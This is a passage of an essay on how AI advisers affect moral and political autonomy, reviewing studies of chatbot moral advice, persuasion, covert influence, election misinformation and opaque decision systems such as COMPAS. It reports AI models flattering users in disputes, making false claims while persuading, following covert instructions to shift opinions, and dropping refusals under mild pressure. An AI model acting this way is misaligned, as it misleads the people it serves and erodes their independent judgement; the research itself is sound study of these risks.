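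These ratings measure what impresses readers, which may not be what is right. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that some came from GPT-4 and others from university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that paper, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style. Dillion and colleagues chose a much stronger human opponent, but their raters could have been responding to style as well.

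Raz's test depends on accuracy, and ChatGPT's record is mixed. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that in December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five when asked several times in different words. Later versions handle that question more carefully, but *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that the advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A user who had learned to trust the old version would have had little reason to extend that trust to the new one.

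Training a system on expert judgement doesn't settle what is right, because experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

Flattery is a more serious problem for Raz's test than inconsistency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases on average. If Marta's friend asked the same assistant whether it would be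 disloyal of her to report him, it might well side with him too. An assistant that favours whoever is asking is least reliable in disputes, which is where people most need an impartial judgement.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict, and telling them the reply came from an AI made no significant difference. Participants also trusted the flattering model more, even though it deserved their trust less.

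An assistant could still pass Raz's test on narrow matters. Someone like Peter might do better by accepting its judgement that a joke in his speech is sexist, provided he has found it reliable on such matters. Broad moral authority is much harder to justify. Even a perfectly accurate assistant might fail Raz's added condition when the question is how much loyalty Marta owes a friend, since people seemingly should answer that for themselves.

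### Whether people weigh the reasons

The experiments suggest that when people accept AI advice, it is often not because they find its reasons convincing. If it were, they would be gaining some of the understanding that Hills values.

Krügel and colleagues showed participants one of ChatGPT's contradictory answers and then asked them about a runaway trolley. In one version, the only way to save five people on the track is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing him when the advice was for the sacrifice and 25% when it was against. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have judged the same way without advice. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This may exaggerate the effect, since people who ignored the advice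 were probably less likely to remember it.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl then tested whether the advice needed an argument to influence people. For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they gave 1,269 people the bridge case with either ChatGPT's full answer or only its recommendation. With the argument, 70% approved of pushing the stranger when advised to and 27% when advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different. Advice attributed to a human moral adviser had much the same effect. The researchers suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out of it.

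Few people will ever have to push a stranger off a bridge. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas instead. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Their three studies, all in the UK, varied a different feature of the advice each time:

- **The adviser's identity (189 people).** GPT-4o's advice was as persuasive under ChatGPT's name as under that of a philosopher with a doctorate, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.
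- **The adviser's record (490 people).** Some participants first saw the chatbot give absurd advice, such as interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't pulling their weight. They trusted it less, but its later advice about the dilemma moved them just as much.
- **The reasons (663 people).** The chatbot recommended the selfish option with good reasons, with no reasons, or with ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient. A bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, and good reasons had no significantly greater effect. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

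Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This fits their results, but the advice without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the $300 offer. A participant who read it may have thought again about the money and persuaded herself. The studies show that the chatbot's reasons added little, which is weaker than showing that people didn't reason.

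Two studies from April 2026 suggest that such changes can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating for misdeeds the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of misdeeds discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change significantly.

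Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so the design makes it hard to separate drift from the chatbot's influence. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the sample was small.

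In the larger study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Afterwards the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and by 0.98 in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

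Lyu and colleagues believe that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. On Hills's account, a test of understanding would need new cases. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, came closer to such a test by asking about public policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. The increase in rule-based thinking was associated with less support for nearly all the policies, but the increase in consequence-based thinking had no consistent effect.

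If these shifts are real, they also weaken the kind of evidence Enoch relied on. He could trust his friend because he had later come to agree with him. If months of conversation change Marta's moral standards, she may later conclude that the assistant was always right, but only because its answers shaped the standards she uses to judge them.

### An adviser that gives verdicts and one that asks questions

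Designers of artificial moral advisers have proposed two main approaches. A verdict-giving adviser tells the user what she ought to do, and some proposals would leave the decision entirely to the machine. A Socratic assistant, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, instead asks her what she means by her terms, whether her facts are right and whether her conclusion follows. It might ask Marta whether she has seen the timesheets, what her friend would say if she spoke to him first, and whether she would hesitate to report a colleague she disliked.

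*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that a person and a system reflect together. Its example is a negotiator who wants a fair deal. Fairness might mean sharing the gains equally, in proportion to what each side put in, or according to need. The system can calculate how an offer scores on such measures and point out a conflict, but the person makes the final decision.

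Nearly all the experiments above tested advice that took a side, so they provide much more evidence about giving verdicts than about asking questions. They give some support to the Socratic approach, because if users largely ignore the reasons attached to a verdict, they may engage more with reasons they have to supply themselves. In the preprint of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the non-flattering model mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which may be why people who talked to it were more willing to make amends. That model still gave its opinion, though, so this isn't a test of Socratic questioning.

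Questions can steer people too. Rahman and colleagues told their models to help people think without recommending anything, yet the conversations still changed which values people emphasised, though only briefly. An assistant that asked Marta only about her friend's children would push her towards silence without stating a view. She would find this influence harder to notice than a plain verdict, because the conclusion would seem to be her own.

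Questioning also has practical drawbacks. It can't make Peter see what he is unable to see, and someone who has to decide within the hour may need an answer. It seems reasonable for an assistant to start with questions and reasons, then give its opinion if the user still wants it. It is unknown whether this produces better judgement than a verdict alone. Researchers could test this by having one group use each approach, then giving both groups new dilemmas some weeks later, without the assistant, and asking them to explain their answers.

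### Losing moral skill through disuse

In a 2015 article, Shannon Vallor gave the best-known argument that relying on machines could weaken people's moral skills, which she compares to a craft. People learn to judge well by facing real situations, acting, seeing the results and adjusting, and good intentions can't replace this practice. If technology handles those situations for them, they stop practising. Machine tools once eroded the skills of metalworkers in this way, and Vallor worries that autonomous weapons could erode soldiers' judgement about killing, and that care robots could erode people's ability to care for each other.

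People would find it harder to do without moral skill than without most skills that machines replace. Marta has to notice that her friend's overtime raises a moral question before she can ask anyone about it, and noticing is part of the skill. If she lost that skill, she wouldn't know what to ask, however good the assistant's answers were.

Vallor accepts that technology could also improve moral skill, and the main reply to her argument builds on this. People have always learned to judge with help from parents, teachers and friends, and Hills regards talking a problem through as an exercise of moral understanding. She also suggests that accepting a reliable person's verdict could be a first step towards a coherent moral outlook. Someone who checks her own answer against an adviser's, and thinks about why the two differ, gets more practice than she would alone.

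The reply shows that advice can train judgement, but only if people use it in the right way. A student learns from a model answer by writing an essay first and then comparing the two, not by copying it. Most participants in Landes and colleagues' third study seem to have been closer to copying. Sven Nyholm, whom *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes, makes a similar point about intelligence when he says that using AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special ability than to acquire it.

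None of these experiments measured anyone's moral skill over months or years, so the argument about disuse remains a prediction. Evidence that professionals lose other skills when they rely on AI makes that prediction plausible. But most people make moral judgements all day, about colleagues, children and neighbours, and an assistant would have to take over a large number of these judgements before anyone had too little practice.

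### The strict Kantian and the looser view

How much Marta loses also depends on which idea of moral autonomy she holds. If she is a strict Kantian, she thinks she must give herself the moral law, so reporting her friend because the assistant told her to would be heteronomy, even if the verdict is correct and she chose the assistant very carefully. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that someone who acts simply because she was told to isn't acting because of her duty. A better track record wouldn't change that, so on this view no adviser could pass a version of Raz's test for moral questions.

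A strict Kantian could still let Marta use the assistant. The assistant could tell her what the overtime rules say, or help her ask whether everyone could act on the principle "I will keep quiet when my friends take money". But she would have to recognise through her own reasoning that the answer is binding. The Kantian would be just as critical if she ignored the assistant and kept quiet out of affection.

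Someone who only wants people to think for themselves would accept that second case, as long as Marta had considered the matter and really believed in loyalty to friends. This looser view also allows some deference. Peter thinks for himself when he works out that he is a poor judge of sexism and decides whom to trust about it. People who hold this view worry about unreflective deference, or a change in moral outlook that a person never noticed and so never had a chance to question.

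The two views therefore favour different assistants. A strict Kantian might approve of an assistant that taught every user to test her principles by Kant's formula, but on the looser view it would be imposing a moral theory, much as Lyu and colleagues' rule-based chatbot did. An assistant that set out several moral approaches and let Marta choose among them would suit the looser view better, though the Kantian would object that the moral law is not a matter of choice.

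## Political autonomy: AI influence on citizens' opinions

If Marta leaves her job on bad advice, she bears most of the consequences herself, but if she votes for the congestion charge on bad advice, she helps impose it on drivers who voted against it. Those drivers can fairly ask why they should pay. The usual democratic answer is that they had a chance to persuade their fellow citizens and failed, which assumes that the majority reached its own judgement. If most voters had simply absorbed the leanings of the company behind their chat assistant, the outvoted drivers would in effect be obeying that company.

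Political legitimacy requires citizens to form their own judgements, as well as an honest count of their votes. People also find it harder to protect their political autonomy than their personal autonomy, since even someone who has never used a chatbot has to obey laws that passed partly because chatbots influenced other citizens' opinions.

### One source for a whole electorate

Suppose 200,000 voters in Marta's city ask the same assistant about the charge. It gives each of them an accurate summary that opens with air quality and mentions the cost to poorer drivers near the end. Nobody could reasonably complain about any one of these conversations, and Marta's sister was far more one-sided over dinner. But her sister influences only a few people, and other voters have relatives who lean the other way, so these slants largely cancel out across the city. The assistant's emphasis is the same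 in every conversation, so if it changes one mind in a hundred, 2,000 votes move in the same direction.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns, companies and states might get the best systems and use them against poorer rivals. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

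In a crude case from May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer what millions of people believe by changing a chatbot's instructions. People noticed the claims because they were so out of place, but Marta would have little chance of noticing a change of emphasis in answers about one local policy, since she sees only her own conversation.

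Newspapers and broadcasters have also reached millions of people, and few of them were neutral. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, points out that voters never had unbiased information. However, rivals can read a newspaper and reply to its slant, while an assistant answers in private and its developer can change all of its answers overnight. Outsiders can partly make up for this by regularly sending an assistant the same questions and comparing the answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. The argument from concentrated influence is therefore strongest where a few assistants dominate and nobody checks them.

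### Why chatbots persuade

The argument also depends on whether assistants can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. In the average condition, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by a similar model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

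Tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than half a point more persuasive on average, although many people had expected the danger to come from this. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Of the eight strategies tested, the most persuasive was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

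Rational persuasion should consist of facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be false or mostly false.

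The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. The people it persuades are responding to reasons but may be poor at checking them, so they can fail the competence conditions for autonomy even though nobody has tricked them.

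Developers can limit this influence through the instructions they give a model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. But instructing the models to provide only accurate information greatly reduced their power to promote conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

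### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid research. The table gives the results for political opinions, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
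|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to the AI by about four points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Without these limits, the AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

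In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to the AI increased donations by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extended to what people did with their own money, at least in small amounts.

People were bad at noticing when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that suggest another weakness. Participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their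 partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. These topics weren't political, but citizens who stop arguing back give up part of how they form a judgement.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

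### Covert and open persuasion compared

In all these experiments, the conversations took place only because the researchers had arranged them. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot could do when people used it for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from three American states, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks:

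- The *covert* group's assistant had instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The *control* group's assistant had no such instructions.
- The *open* group used the same unmodified assistant as the control group, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view.

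Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. By that measure, the covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

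Most of the covert group heard very little of the argument. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Low exposure isn't the whole explanation, though, since people whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. A passing mention of basic income in a chat about household bills is also a weak argument.

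An open attempt to persuade people moved their opinions about ten times as far as hidden influence did. This result undermines the assumption that hidden influence must be the greater danger because people can't resist what they don't notice. A regulator or developer who looked only for hidden influence would miss the larger measured effect.

But the two treatments also differed in length, focus and timing, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding an influence makes it weak. The covert passages that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. If the open effect faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 within a year, though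 the covert effect would presumably fade too.

Velez and colleagues' side experiment supports the same point. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. The slanted writing assistants described earlier had effects of about 0.2, mostly unnoticed. A hidden slant therefore seems able to move opinions appreciably when people are already discussing the subject, but it works poorly when the assistant has to wait for a chance to bring the subject up.

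Autonomy depends on whether influence is open or covert, as well as on how large its effect is. If an assistant openly argues for the congestion charge, Marta can ask for the other side, check its figures or close the app. She may do none of these, and the evidence on false claims suggests that she would often miss an error, but she knows that the assistant is trying to persuade her. If the assistant is following a covert instruction from the company, she doesn't know that there is anything to check. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the company would wrong her even if she didn't change her mind.

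Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This might deter a company from covert persuasion, but only weakly, because these participants trusted and used the assistant about as much as the control group did.

### From shifted opinions to elections

None of these experiments measured an effect on an election result. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a voter has to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation.

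Outside experiments, most people don't seek such conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterm elections. In the logs that Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied, people asked for political facts far more often than for judgements. Velez and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

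A rough calculation can combine reach and persuasiveness. If a chatbot had argued openly for the same side with all of those 8% and moved them by 21 points, the overall vote would have shifted by about 1.7 points. That assumes far too much, because most of them wanted facts, people's minds are harder to change about candidates than about basic income, and the effect fades. If a company gave a covert instruction to an assistant that half the electorate used, and it moved those users by 1 point, the overall vote would shift by half a point. This assumption is also generous, since the true effect could be zero and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But a covert instruction could influence people who never ask for political advice, so the gap between open and covert persuasion could be much smaller in an election than in the experiment.

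Some experiments more closely resemble real campaigns. PsyPost describes trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters nearly four points on a 100-point scale of support for a presidential candidate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Both results are based on what participants said during the study, so they don't show how people voted.

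In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already swung large numbers of votes, but a weaker reason to doubt smaller effects. An assistant that shifted the vote by half a point could decide a close race, and the shift would be almost impossible to detect because an election result has so many other causes.

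An assistant might also affect a citizen's opinions without changing which side she is on. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI about housing, immigration and economic policy reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen their views had no such effect. Less confidence may be an improvement in someone who had never heard the other side, but it would be a loss if Marta gave up a well-founded view because an assistant raised objections faster than she could answer them.

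### Losing a vote through a wrong answer

A chatbot can also keep Marta from voting without changing her opinions. If it tells her that the registration deadline is Friday when it is actually Tuesday, she may miss it and have no say in the congestion charge, even if she knows exactly what she thinks of it. This is a failure of agency that the chatbot itself causes.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the midterms, using questions from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. The nonprofit published these figures in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), and McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI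 chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the two versions and found similar results.

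The services refused, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This is a problem for political equality as well as accuracy, because a voter's chance of getting help depended on the language she asked in.

Other tests produced different error rates. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which chatbots were about 92% to 95% accurate on most questions about times, places, methods and eligibility. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of answers incomplete or outdated, a stricter standard than counting only wrong answers. The rates depend on the questions, the chatbots and what counts as an error, so no single figure describes the risk. Even the lowest error rate is high for facts that election offices publish and that voters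 may get only one chance to act on.

NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All of them declined at first, but when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, all except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the imaginary liberal and conservative voters. Anthropic said that Claude made its lists in response to criteria in the prompts. Matching candidates to a voter's stated views may help her if the facts are right, and she can check the match. The reporters used only a few prompts, but they showed that an initial refusal is a poor safeguard if users can overcome it with mild pressure.

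### Informing citizens and finding common ground

AI tools' errors have to be weighed against how voters would otherwise get their information. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters won't spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options, and that AI tools have become much more accurate than a year earlier. When NPR tested chatbots on false stories from foreign propaganda, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An expert NPR consulted said a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine.

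The power to persuade can also serve political autonomy. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, cheap and skilled advocacy could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents. A tenants' group that can't afford a lobbyist could use an assistant to make its case against the congestion charge. A chatbot that persuades people by giving them a lot of information may also leave them better informed, if the information is accurate and they can absorb it.

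AI can also help citizens deliberate with each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and another predicts how far participants would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the results, and the system revises them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that it took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's.

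People can find common ground without all reaching the same opinion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground can consist of propositions people accept for the sake of the discussion, or of a clear statement of where they disagree. Marta's neighbours might agree that night-shift workers need an exemption and still disagree about whether to have a charge. Establishing this would be useful because they could then argue about the charge itself.

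People's preference for the machine's statements is only modest evidence that the machine improves political judgement. They may like a statement because it is well written or avoids the hardest question. The system also does not inform participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so a group with false beliefs about traffic could reach an agreement based on them. Volpe objects that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. The argument from concentrated influence applies here too, because whoever designs the mediator decides what counts as a good statement for every group that uses it.

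Later work tries to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) describes how Tessler and colleagues have since presented AI mediation as a way to handle political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma between wide participation, good deliberation and equality. Another system, Pol.is, has participants vote on statements and groups participants by their votes, which maps the disagreement without reducing it to one text. All these systems depend on people having the time to read, write and come back.

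*Habermolt* therefore proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This could help represent carers and night-shift workers who could never attend a public meeting. But deliberation is also how citizens find out what they think. Marta might go into a discussion opposed to the charge, hear from a neighbour whose child has asthma, and change her mind. If her AI representative had that conversation for her, it could report a compromise that matched her original opinion without her having had the chance to reconsider it.

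## Political autonomy: public decisions by systems people cannot contest

Suppose the congestion charge passes, and Marta's city uses software to decide who is exempt. Marta applies because she drives to see disabled tenants. The city sends her a letter turning her down and giving her score, 41 out of 100. The official who signed the letter doesn't know how the software produced the score, and the company that sells it won't tell either of them. Marta can't find out whether the city applied its own rule to her correctly, so she has no way to challenge the decision, even though nobody has changed her opinion of the charge or kept her from voting on it.

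### A test of reasonable endorsement

In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham explain what is wrong with decisions like this one. They start from the idea that people have their own values and can accept fair terms for living together, so respecting a person means treating her in ways she could accept, either because they serve her own ends or because they belong to a fair arrangement. They conclude that an institution may subject people to a decision system only if principles that all of them could reasonably endorse would allow it.

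A person can reasonably endorse a system and still dislike its results. A bad teacher may hate losing her job, but she can't reasonably object to an accurate method of finding bad teachers. In the part of the book called *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, four factors determine whether people could endorse a system:

- **Reliability.** The system should be consistently accurate, though it need not be perfect.
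- **Responsibility.** It should judge people only on things they are responsible for. A teacher whose students do badly because their classroom has no air conditioning shouldn't get a low score for it.
- **Stakes.** A teacher might accept a rough score that only she sees, but not one that could end her career.
- **Relative burden.** The system shouldn't burden some people more than others for arbitrary reasons, or add to a disadvantage they already have.

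A utilitarian could also condemn an unreliable system that costs people their jobs, so the test doesn't show that autonomy is the only value at stake. But the test does explain why one wrongly dismissed teacher has a complaint even if the system improves schools overall. Secrecy can stop people from finding out how a system does on any of the four factors, though it isn't one of them.

### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

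In February 2013, a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis was the driver. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff choose supervision and treatment. COMPAS compares a defendant's criminal record and interview answers with data about other offenders, then rates his risk of reoffending from one to ten on three scales. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three.

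The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Northpointe treated its method of weighing the factors and calculating the scores as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and his answers to 21 questions, such as how many arrests he had, but not how the answers produced the scores. An expert witness testified that a sentencing judge wouldn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

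Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check his answers and dispute the scores, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same assessment he had. But the court also ruled that judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must carry written cautions, including that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. For example, someone who is young, unemployed and was first arrested early in life can get a high score for risk of violence without ever having been violent.

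The justices relied partly on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Either that was true, and the score was harmless but served no purpose, or Loomis went to prison partly because of a calculation he couldn't check. The experiments with slanted writing assistants showed that people are poor judges of such influence, and warnings didn't reduce it there. Written cautions may work better in court, because judges have more training and must explain their decisions, but the ruling offers no evidence that they do. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Her colleagues had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

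Rubel and colleagues accept that COMPAS is moderately reliable, since researchers associated with Northpointe found it accurate in about 68% of cases. Their main objection is that its questionnaire asks about things defendants aren't responsible for, such as how old they were when their parents separated and whether a relative has ever been to jail. They think people could more easily endorse COMPAS as a way to choose treatment, where the stakes are lower.

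The tool may also burden black defendants more. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each group, four in five high-risk defendants reoffend and one in five low-risk defendants do, but that the tool puts 60 of 100 black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants in the high-risk category:

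| Group of 100 | Rated high-risk | High-risk but do not reoffend | All who do not reoffend | Share of these wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 60 | 12 | 44 | 27% |
| White defendants | 20 | 4 | 68 | 6% |

A high rating indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, yet a black defendant who would never reoffend is over four times as likely to receive one as a similar defendant in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't always meet both standards of fairness. A defendant who can't examine the method can't argue about which standard it should meet.

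Loomis lacked adequate information, which is a competence condition. He could dispute the number of his arrests but not the weight that Northpointe gave them. COMPAS did not change his beliefs or values, so no authenticity condition failed. His political autonomy also suffered, because the state owed him reasons for his sentence and could not fully explain one of the reasons it gave.

### The Houston teachers

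From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the state average. The district based its rating on this result divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest rating, so a teacher at −2.01 got a lower rating than one at −1.99, although the difference between their scores was meaningless.

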